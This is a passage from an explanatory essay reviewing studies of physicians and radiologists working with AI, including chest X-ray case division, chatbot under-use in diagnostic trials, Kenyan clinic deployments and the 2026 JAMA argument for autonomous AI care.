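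The rule assigns few cases to radiologists with AI assistance because either the AI alone or the radiologist alone usually does better. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, seeing its probability helps the radiologist, but the AI alone is still more accurate. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, especially if they can't see its probability. This rule is a form of selective automation, and some breast-screening programmes divide cases in a similar way. Both sides of the dispute get part of what they want, because the rule automates about half of the cases and, in most of the rest, redesigns assistance by hiding the AI's probability from the radiologist.

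The answer changes if radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, because there is no reason to hide the AI's probability from readers who do. If a miss cost $10,000, AI alone would decide only the 21% of cases mentioned earlier, and these radiologists would read the rest with the AI's probability in view. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend separating radiologists from the AI only as long as the mistakes persist. They suggest studying whether training or experience can correct the mistakes, which their experiment did not test. The example of the shadow suggests that training would have to teach radiologists about overlap as well as about the AI's accuracy.

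Other redesigns may lie between showing the AI's probability and hiding it. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, let the rule also choose how to present the AI's output, for instance with a warning about its reliability. On several tasks, including one with recorded radiologist readings, this approach did as well as or better than the alternatives tested.

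A rule like this might also change how radiologists read once they noticed that they were receiving mainly cases on which the AI was uncertain. In the experiment, the unassisted radiologists read an ordinary mix of cases, and the calculation assumes that they would read the same way under the rule. Two of the researchers later tested rules for dividing cases in an experiment with fact-checkers.

### Which radiologists gain from AI

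A hospital might try to avoid the problem by giving the AI only to the radiologists it helps. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify them, using 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. The AI's effect varied considerably, from raising one radiologist's average error by 1.3 points to lowering another's by 1.4 points. Unassisted errors ranged from about 6 to 14 on the same scale of 0 to 100.

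Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not significantly predict which radiologists would gain from AI. Neither did accuracy without AI, when Yu and colleagues measured accuracy and improvement on separate cases. When they measured both on the same cases, they found a strong association, with weaker radiologists appearing to gain more. Using the same cases can mislead because some radiologists look weak after being unlucky on a few cases, and they will tend to improve on those cases the next time, with or without AI.

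The same problem may affect one result from Agarwal and colleagues, that AI harmed confident radiologists and helped uncertain ones. They sorted readings by the unassisted answer and then measured the change from it, so chance variation in the unassisted answers could produce some of that pattern. The sorting in the table above also depends partly on those answers. The finding that AI does harm when the AI itself is uncertain doesn't have this weakness, because chance variation in a radiologist's unassisted answer can't affect the AI's probability.

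The size of the AI's error did matter. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts' average, assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, assistance increased their error by 16.8 points. This is a reason to build more accurate AI, but it doesn't help a hospital choose who should use it, because when a radiologist reads an X-ray, nobody yet knows how wrong the AI is.

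Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that two characteristics together may predict which radiologists gain more from AI. He was testing whether a result from an earlier experiment with online participants also held for all 227 radiologists. For each radiologist, he measured accuracy without AI and the gap between average confidence and accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than others with similar gaps, and radiologists with smaller gaps gained more than others with similar accuracy. The confidence gap alone did not predict who gained more.

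This fits the idea that people benefit from AI when they have mistakes to correct and can tell when they might be making one. But the associations are small. A typical difference in accuracy between radiologists (one standard deviation) was associated with a difference of 0.7 percentage points in the gain from AI, and a typical difference in the confidence gap with 0.5 points. Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and two other measures of how well confidence matched reality showed no significant association.

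He also found that average accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. This is compatible with the main results, which showed no average gain. His measure covers 15 findings, most of them absent in most patients, and depends only on whether a radiologist's probability falls on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. For now, a hospital that wants to know which radiologists an AI helps would have to test them individually on realistic cases, as Yu and colleagues recommend.

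### What the results depend on

The AI's advantage depends heavily on the standard used to judge accuracy. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the five experts' verdict with the average reading of the other participants, even though the expert standard should have counted against the AI, because the experts had the clinical history and the AI did not. The AI beat 43% of the radiologists when the participants setting the standard had the history, and 48% when they had only the image. Against the image-only standard, AI assistance also increased radiologists' average distance from that standard by about 9%.

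Radiologists who read like the other participants naturally score better against the participants' average, so that average isn't clearly a better standard than one set by five specialists. The AI's lead also held up under most of the other standards the researchers tried. But if the participants' average is closer to the truth, the AI was only an ordinary reader, and the case for automation is much weaker. Under either standard, an AI gets no credit for being right when the radiologists who set the standard share a mistake.

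The evidence is stronger for double counting than for automation neglect. Radiologists may use the probability slider differently, so that one person's 70% means the same as another's 50%. When the researchers adjusted the unassisted probabilities to match how often the experts found each condition, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64, making the weights nearly equal. The version of the equation with double counting still fitted best. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

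Results also varied by finding. The AI beat 89% of radiologists at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but only 42% at detecting edema, or fluid in the lungs. The rule for dividing cases applies to one finding at a time, but a radiologist's report covers many. If a radiologist has to open an X-ray to check one uncertain finding, letting the AI decide another on the same X-ray saves little time, so the $4.90 saving is probably an overestimate. Few patients had an AI probability above 80%, so the experiment supports letting the AI rule findings out much more than letting it confirm them.

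CheXpert is also old. A better model, especially one that could use the clinical history, might outperform radiologists on many of the cases the rule now gives them. Researchers have since begun testing newer systems with radiologists. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), for example, describes a trial with 297 patients at three hospitals in China, which tested a system built on a DeepSeek model.

Testing rules for dividing cases requires readings by the same kind of radiologists with and without AI, and few such readings exist. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) tests such a rule on the data from this experiment and describes the dataset as the only suitable public one. The researchers had to simulate the AI and the assisted radiologists to repeat the test on two larger collections of X-rays, so the evidence from real assisted readings came from the same 324 patients.

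## Physicians diagnosing with a chatbot

Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities on the screen without having to ask. A physician with a chatbot has to decide what to ask and how much of the case to type in, so they can do worse than the AI without ever seeing its answer. This makes it harder to interpret the best-known result of this kind, a trial in which Goh and colleagues found that physicians using GPT-4 scored 76% and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

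### The cases and the scoring

The 50 physicians, 26 of them fully trained and 24 still in residency, joined through email lists at three American medical centres in late 2023. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Goh and colleagues chose the six from a collection of 105 that earlier researchers had used to evaluate diagnostic software. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4's training data could not have included them. Each case included the patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results. The researchers reworded phrases that would have given the answer away, describing "livedo reticularis", for example, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

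For each case, physicians filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Two graders marked every grid without knowing who had written it. Empty boxes and wrong entries earned no points. The final diagnosis was worth only two points, so the score mostly reflects how fully and correctly someone set out their reasoning.

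Physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, but the confidence interval runs from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. For the final diagnosis alone, the odds of a correct answer were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, though the interval runs from 0.7 to 2.8.

To score GPT-4 alone, a researcher gave it each complete case three times, for 18 answers in total, using a prompt the team had refined over several versions. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than physicians with ordinary references, with an interval from 2 to 30, so it was probably ahead on these cases, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Its score depended on the researchers' prompt and on the clinicians who had examined the patients and written up the cases.

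### Why the physicians fell short of GPT-4

One explanation is that physicians treated the chatbot like a search engine. "We can pop a whole case into the computer," Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, said in an article carried by Medical Brief, but many physicians typed short questions instead. They may also have written worse prompts than the researchers did, or seen the right answer and dismissed it because it contradicted their first impression. The trial tested none of these explanations, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out.

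In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) examined whether physicians' scores were related to how much of a case they entered into the chatbot. They interviewed 22 physicians about how they used GPT-4 on sample cases. Some pasted in the whole case because it was easiest. Others pasted only parts, fearing that the full text would overwhelm the chatbot, or wrote their own summary. One physician who wrote summaries disliked the feeling of "outsourcing all of my thinking". Others typed brief queries of a sentence or less. The researchers also sorted chat logs from two trials, 253 cases in all, by how much of the case the physician had entered. Pasting everything and typing brief queries were the most common approaches, and neither was associated with higher scores.

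If missing information had caused the gap, physicians who pasted in the whole case should have scored closer to GPT-4 alone, since they gave it nearly the same information as the researchers did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because physicians chose their own approach and may have pasted in the cases they found hardest. Siden and colleagues also didn't check how good GPT-4's replies were. Still, the result suggests that the problem was more likely how physicians used the replies than what they typed. Because the scoring grid was so detailed, a physician could lose many points without rejecting anything GPT-4 said, just by reading its list of diagnoses and not copying down the findings that supported each one.

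In *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*, Healy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 physicians in the UK and found more direct evidence of under-use. Each physician answered structured questions on four cases, two of them with access to a language model. Access raised their scores from 66.3% with conventional resources to 73.7%, but that was still 21.3 points below the model alone, which puts the model at about 95%. According to the logs, physicians put only 30% of the questions directly to the model.

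A rough calculation suggests how much that matters. Suppose physicians copied the model's answer to every question they asked it, and answered the rest as well as they did with conventional resources:

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 66.3% ≈ 74.9%

The physicians actually scored 73.7%. On these assumptions, nearly the whole gap comes from questions they didn't ask the model, and about one point comes from misusing its answers. The assumptions could be wrong. If physicians asked about the questions they found hardest, copying the answers would have raised their scores more than these assumptions imply, which would mean they wasted some of the help. An answer to one question may also have helped with another.

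### Why under-use needs a different remedy

When a physician sees the AI's answer and chooses a worse one, better judgment about the AI's errors would help, and so would taking away the choice. Training in how to spot those errors would do little for a physician who never consults the AI. The remedy for under-use is a system that answers every question without being asked. Healy and colleagues propose making the model a default part of the work, along with training in how to use it.

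Full automation would close the gap too. But under-use doesn't show that physicians make the AI's answers worse, because we don't know what they would have done with answers they never saw. Asking the chatbot also takes time, and the proof that extra evidence can't hurt assumes that getting it takes no time or effort. A physician with about nine minutes per case, as in the American trial, may reasonably ask only when in doubt, but people don't always doubt the answers they have got wrong.

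When the AI's answer is always on the screen, the physician has to decide in every case whether to accept it. A redesign that fixes under-use can therefore reveal that physicians override the AI when they shouldn't. Some later trials vary whether the physician or the AI answers first, which affects mistaken overriding more than under-use.

### Management decisions

GPT-4 alone no longer outperformed physicians using it when Goh's group studied management (decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up) instead of diagnosis. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases based on real patients, with new information arriving in stages. Half had GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone five times on each case.

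| Trial | Ordinary references | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Healy and colleagues, diagnosis | 66.3% | 73.7% | about 95% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it after statistical adjustment, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, though the interval for that comparison is wide enough that either could have led by 7 to 9 points.

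Management questions often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the lung, which is quite likely to be cancer, an immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back. A later, scheduled one may be best for a patient whose hospital reliably arranges follow-up, and a patient with a short life expectancy may need only repeat scans. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes these contextual factors as crucial to the decision. Physicians interviewed by Siden and colleagues complained that GPT-4's management advice was too broad and ignored such details, and said they relied more on their own experience.

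The physicians may still have contributed something despite the tie, because good and bad changes to GPT-4's answers can cancel out. But the AI had no lead for a redesign to make up, and automation would have saved more than 13 minutes of a physician's time per case without lowering the score on this rubric.

The rubric is a weak basis for that conclusion, because it gave credit for good suggestions and took nothing off for bad ones. Longer answers also scored higher. Adjusting for length cut the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7, so part of the improvement may have come from thoroughness. Thoroughness could also inflate GPT-4's lead in the diagnostic trial, where the model fills in every box and physicians are short of time. When graders rated the physicians' answers for potential harm, they found little difference between the two groups, with severe harm possible in 7.7% of answers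 with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. Anyone arguing for removing the physician would need the same rating for GPT-4 alone.

### Training, wrong advice and spoken consultations

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) observes that many of the physicians in these studies had never used an advanced chatbot. In Goh's first trial, 5 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had never used one. Physicians who used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the others gained nothing, but the groups were too small to tell whether experience made the difference.

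Training might close some of the gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team trained physicians to use language models and then randomized them. According to LUMS, Qazi's university, the 58 physicians in the trial averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. This 28-point gain is much larger than the 2-point gain in the American trial. Both groups had received the training, though, so the trial measured the effect of GPT-4o on trained physicians, not the effect of training. The Pakistani physicians also had more room to improve, since the Americans scored 74% without a model.

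Trained physicians remain vulnerable to the AI's mistakes. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. The researchers chose how often the AI was wrong, so this loss can't be subtracted from the gains in the other trials. Consulting the AI more often would fix under-use, but it would also expose physicians to more of its errors.

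*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that physicians did not have to query. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In some consultations, the assistant, built on GPT-4o, listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask the patient. The physicians' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was also right more often with the assistant (57% against 47.8%), though that difference could be due to chance.

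The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, which let them estimate how far its errors spread. When its leading suggestions were wrong, physicians who could see them gave a matching first diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't. This difference may also be due to chance, but it is large enough to take seriously. The benefit is probably smaller in practice than in the simulation, because the unassisted physicians had no reference works and the researchers chose difficult cases. The study tested a commercial product whose maker employs one of the three researchers.

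In at least one experiment, people and a language model together did better than either alone. The review *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education* reports that Roemer and colleagues measured 77.5% accuracy for people and a model together, 71.6% for the model alone and 32.4% for people alone. A large lead for the AI therefore doesn't by itself show that people have nothing to contribute.

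### Evidence from working clinics

The largest test with real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi and a neighbouring county. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat most patients. A tool called AI Consult sends their notes to GPT-4o as they type and displays advice automatically, the kind of default that Healy and colleagues recommend.

Korom and colleagues first studied the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda had to work to get clinicians to use the tool, and the researchers think the result depended on that effort.

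*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to 1 more failure per 1,000 patients. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

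The experts also reviewed 1,000 visits in which the tool had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. They judged its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of these visits. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 284 visits, while officers departed from the advice at least in part in 805. Even if all 284 justified responses were departures, only 35% of the departures would have been justified, well below the half needed to improve on the AI when all errors are equally serious.

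Displaying the advice automatically did not get officers to follow it, and wrongly overriding it looks like a bigger problem here than under-use. The 35% reflects the judgment of experts reading records, though, and doesn't directly measure how accurate the overrides were. The experts couldn't see everything the officer saw, and a departure they thought unjustified may have done no harm. The trial also didn't test AI alone, which would have been hard to do because GPT-4o worked from notes that an officer had typed after talking to the patient.

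Vignette trials score only what people write, which is a limitation because notes can improve while outcomes stay the same. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined the same patients and judged both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

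### What written cases can show about removing physicians

Some commentators have taken GPT-4's 92% as an argument for letting AI practise without physicians. Written cases can support part of that argument by showing that a model given a complete case file can set out the diagnostic reasoning better than most physicians given the same file. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4, and the newer OpenAI o1 outperformed physicians in a study by researchers at Harvard and Stanford. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) explains that the study included raw emergency department records, which addresses the objection that vignettes are tidied up. JMIR's report on the same work still calls for prospective trials.

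Giving the physician and the AI the same written case also removes most of the physician's contextual information. In a clinic, the physician may know that the patient looks worse than last week or is unlikely to take the tablets. Without that information, the experiment can show how physicians misuse the AI but very little of what they could add to it. Goh and colleagues acknowledged that their study lacked this context. Physicians' poor performance on written cases is therefore weak evidence about what a hospital would lose by removing them.

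Even an unedited emergency record depends on nurses and physicians, who decided what to ask, what to examine and what to write down. When Johri, Rajpurkar and colleagues had AI conduct the interview itself, its diagnostic accuracy fell, in some cases from 82% to 63%, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*. Models also seem weaker at the stage where a clinician decides what to ask next. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues found current models highly accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possibilities.

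AI may take over more of this work. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE, a Google system that talks with patients and manages their care over several visits. The researchers tested it in a randomized, blinded simulation of a clinical examination. Such a system could take a patient's history itself, but it would still need someone to feel an abdomen or listen to a heart.

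If the physician is removed, a patient with no medical training has to describe the problem to the AI and act on its answer. BJGP Life's *AI in primary care* describes an Oxford experiment in which members of the public used chatbots to assess medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in the vast majority of cases. People using the models did so less often than a control group without them, and were no better at choosing between self-care, a family doctor and an ambulance. Simulated conversations in which a second language model played the patient had gone well and did not reveal these problems.

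## The 2026 proposal to let AI practise without physicians

In August 2026, four writers argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, even those who use AI. Their opinion piece, "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?", draws on other people's studies. The lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House health adviser. His co-author Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow at the university.

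The other two would profit if the argument prevailed. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI company that offers primary care online, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is also a partner in an investment firm with health-care holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. In *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS*, Sharma wondered whether this was "the strongest possible conflict of interest". The oncologist Vinay Prasad was less troubled, reasoning that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a good reason to check the evidence closely, but they don't make the argument wrong.

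The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI already matches or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic diseases.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, so a physician who corrects the AI will tend to make care worse.
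3. The gap will widen, because physicians distrust algorithms and will lose skill as they come to rely on them.
4. Autonomous AI that outperforms physicians will therefore probably be ready for some medical work, and perhaps a lot of it, by 2030.

### How AI did on the five tasks

Summaries of the essay give the main results behind the claim about the five tasks. They appear in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) and epocrates.

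| Measure | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint, rated favourably | Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations | 97% | 50% |
| Asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body, rated favourably | Same | 88% | 35% |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | Same | 90% | 37% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | OpenAI's o3, 377 complex cases | 60% | 15.9% (on 302 of the cases) |
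| Cost of tests per case | Microsoft's diagnostic system, 56 difficult cases | $2,396 | $2,963 |
| Optimal treatment recommendation | Cedars-Sinai's system, 461 real visits | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Time to reach the best insulin dose | Voice-based AI, patients with type 2 diabetes | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Microsoft's system also reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as the physicians did. But the physicians compared with it could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and those compared with AMIE had to interview patients by text chat. Part of the difference in the insulin trial may come from how easily patients could reach the AI rather than from better judgment about doses.

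Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also acknowledge that physicians matched or outperformed AI in a few studies since 2024, for example at diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat, and that language models can behave unpredictably when researchers try to provoke errors. But they argue that many studies understate what AI can do, because researchers tested general-purpose models without adapting them to the task.

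In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects to what the studies measured. Researchers on quality of care distinguish its structures (such as staffing), its processes (what clinicians do) and its outcomes (what happens to patients). Hospitals have spent decades improving processes that were easy to measure, and often found that patients did no better. Nearly everything in the table measures a process, and none of it shows whether patients recovered. Ranji points to the randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, where the records improved but treatment failure did not clearly fall.

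That trial is an awkward example because it tested clinicians using AI, not AI alone. Emanuel could say that the clinicians' frequent departures from the tool's advice are exactly the problem he describes. But the general objection still stands, because to show that AI alone gives better care, researchers would have to compare its patients' outcomes with those of physicians' patients.

Even the process of making treatment decisions is hard to score. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) quotes them as writing that departing from the technically correct answer "is often good medicine". A score based on agreement with guidelines would count this as a mistake.

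In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Robert Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will often beat physicians when someone has already collected the facts of a case. He doubted that patients could supply those facts, because they usually don't know which details matter. He cited the Oxford experiment, in which members of the public did no better with chatbots than without them. He published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who point out that the participants were describing someone else's illness. A participant whose scenario mentioned the worst headache of the patient's life might tell the chatbot only about a bad headache, which a real patient would be unlikely to do.

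This is a fair criticism of the Oxford experiment, but it also weakens the AMIE results, since the patients in those consultations were actors. Wachter himself expects AI to learn to piece together an accurate account of a messy case. He mainly disagrees about what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments.

The 2026 proposal makes an exception for radiology, where it argues that people and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. But AI's failure to reliably beat physicians doesn't show that the two work best together. In the chest X-ray experiment, showing radiologists the AI's predictions brought no average gain, and dividing the cases between radiologists and AI looked more promising.

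### Whether a physician makes the AI worse

Emanuel and his co-authors base their claim that people lower the AI's performance on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians using it, and the 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. This is weaker than the claim, because the teams may only have tied with the AI. If they did, removing the physician would save time but wouldn't make care more accurate.

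The proposal also applies its standards for evidence inconsistently. epocrates reports that it dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But the proposal relies on the 106 experiments, many of which used much simpler systems than ChatGPT. The 2026 repeat of the meta-analysis of those experiments gives the proposal stronger support, because it found a similar shortfall with generative AI.

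Emanuel's reasoning, as he explained to Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, is that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, physicians who correct it will introduce more errors than they remove. The arithmetic supports him, because at that accuracy physicians would break even only by overriding the AI in cases where it is 500 times as likely as usual to be wrong.

None of the systems in the table comes close to 99.9%. o3 is right in 60% of cases, so its errors are common and a physician doesn't need to be nearly as good at finding them as with a 99.9% system. But the physician also needs a better diagnosis to replace the wrong one, and physicians who name the right diagnosis in 15.9% of such cases will seldom have one. On very hard cases, then, the argument for leaving the AI's answer alone depends less on the AI's accuracy than on how little most physicians could add.

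The Cedars-Sinai study, by Zeltzer and colleagues, comes closest to a test with real patients. The AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended a treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made the final decision. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal 10 percentage points more often than the physicians' decisions. Emanuel and Baker-Butler take this as proof that AI can beat physicians using it even when nobody has prepared the case.

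The study is better evidence than a written case, but it has serious limits. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the visits were for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the reviewers were not blinded. In 21% of cases, the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything. A clinic that used this system without physicians would have nobody to treat those patients, so the study supports selective automation more than full automation. Some physicians may not have read the AI's recommendation, in which case part of the gap came from their not using it.

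A commenter on Prasad's essay offered another explanation of why physicians add so little in experiments. An expert has usually checked the facts of each case beforehand, so the physician has no errors in it to correct. Real records contain old mistakes that are copied from note to note. The commenter cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers planted a single false detail in clinical material, and the models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their outputs. A physician who asks the patient can find out that the record is wrong. This is a plausible reason to expect physicians to add more in a clinic than on paper, though physicians also copy mistakes from old notes, and the Cedars-Sinai result points the other way.

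### What happened in chess

Emanuel and his co-authors suggest that medicine may follow the same course as chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an unaided person last beat a computer in 2005. By 2017, they write, computers alone had also overtaken the best teams of people and computers.

These dates fit the prediction that people eventually stop being useful, but not the general rule that AI alone beats a team as soon as it consistently beats people. If the best teams stayed ahead until about 2017, they were better than computers alone for up to twelve years after unaided people stopped winning. But those teams were made up of people who were unusually good at working with a computer. An ordinary player who overruled a chess program in 2010 would probably have made its moves worse, much as an ordinary physician may make a chatbot's answers worse.

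Chess also gives the player no contextual information that the program lacks. Both see the whole board, so the player can contribute only better judgment about the position, and that contribution shrinks as the program improves. A physician may know something missing from the AI's input, such as that the patient can't afford the drug. Better reasoning by the AI won't remove that advantage, although having the AI ask the patient about money might.

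### Distrust of algorithms

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice, even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Medical Economics reports the essay's claim that this aversion appeared in about 75% of studies on the topic and is strongest among highly trained experts. That figure is a share of studies, so it doesn't show how many good recommendations people reject. The chest X-ray experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect, because the radiologists adjusted their judgments only about a quarter as much as the AI's evidence justified. Some of that shortfall may have come from difficulty judging the evidence rather than from distrust.

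Emanuel and his co-authors treat distrust and loss of skill as both making teams worse, but the two partly offset each other. Physicians who distrust the AI keep making their own judgments, which maintains their skill. Those who trust it completely may lose skill, but they also stop making its answers worse.

In the earlier example, 12 overrides, 4 of them good, lowered the AI's score from 90 to 86. If the reader loses skill and only 2 of the 12 are good, the score falls to 82. If that reader stops overriding the AI, the score returns to 90. The gap between the AI alone and the AI with a physician therefore widens only if physicians lose skill and keep overriding about as often. This could well happen, since people may not notice that their skill has declined, but nobody has shown that it does.

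### The colonoscopy study

The essay's example of skill loss is a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, Harvey (2025) reports that the researchers followed 19 doctors at four centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced an AI that helps to spot growths, the doctors used it for some procedures and not for others.

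| Procedures | Share in which doctors found precancerous growths |
|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 25.3% |

In procedures done without AI, the rate fell by 6 points, about a fifth of its original level. The comparison covers 1,443 procedures between September 2021 and March 2022. If about half of them took place before AI was introduced, the true fall could be from 1.5 to 10.5 points.

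The study was observational. The researchers compared the same centres before and after the AI arrived, with no group of doctors who never used it, so anything else that changed in those months could have caused the fall. For instance, the number of procedures increased, and some experts think tired doctors missed more growths. Even with AI, the rate was lower than before the AI arrived, which is surprising if the AI helps and nothing else had changed. Tiredness or a healthier group of patients could have lowered both later figures, as could skill loss if the AI made up for only half of it.

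Harvey reports that the researchers thought the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. Doctors could probably recover lost concentration faster than lost ability. To find out which these doctors had lost, researchers would have to assign some doctors to use AI and others not to, test both groups without it, and test them again after a period of practice.

### Why skill loss counts against both remedies

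If the fall was real, it weakens the case for having a physician check the AI. The physician has to notice growths that the AI misses, and using the AI seems to erode that skill. A hospital's physicians might therefore become less able to supervise the AI within months of its introduction.

But physicians who are removed from a task stop practising it altogether. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals would still need skilled doctors who don't rely solely on AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline. Rodman said in Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025) that "we're screwed" if AI remains imperfect while physicians forget how to work without it.

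As a rough illustration, suppose an AI alone is right in 90% of cases, a physician in regular practice in 80%, and one out of practice in 70%, and the AI is unavailable 1% of the time. Letting physicians fall out of practice then lowers average accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Giving them 5% of all cases to keep them in practice would lower it by 0.5 points, because they are less accurate than the AI on those cases. To maximize average accuracy, a hospital should therefore let its physicians fall out of practice.

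The average doesn't show how the harm would be distributed. When a system fails, it affects every patient at once, including some in an emergency with no other hospital nearby. Worse, it may give wrong answers without any sign of a fault, and someone has to be skilled enough to notice. Hospitals can prepare for this without keeping a physician on every case. Harvey suggests days without AI, tests of how well doctors perform on their own, and drills for outages. Practice on old cases with known answers would take time but wouldn't put any patient at a disadvantage.

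### What has to happen by 2030

The forecast that autonomous AI will be ready for some work by 2030 concerns the technology's abilities, and the four authors say much else has to change before clinics can use it. epocrates notes that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability both assume a human supervisor. Because the rules require a physician, researchers can rarely test AI alone on patients, and the lack of such tests is partly why the rules remain.

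In August the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, issued a discussion paper about assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). A few autonomous products are already in use. Emanuel expects people to forgive deaths caused by physicians more readily than deaths caused by machines, which would slow adoption even of a system that caused fewer deaths.

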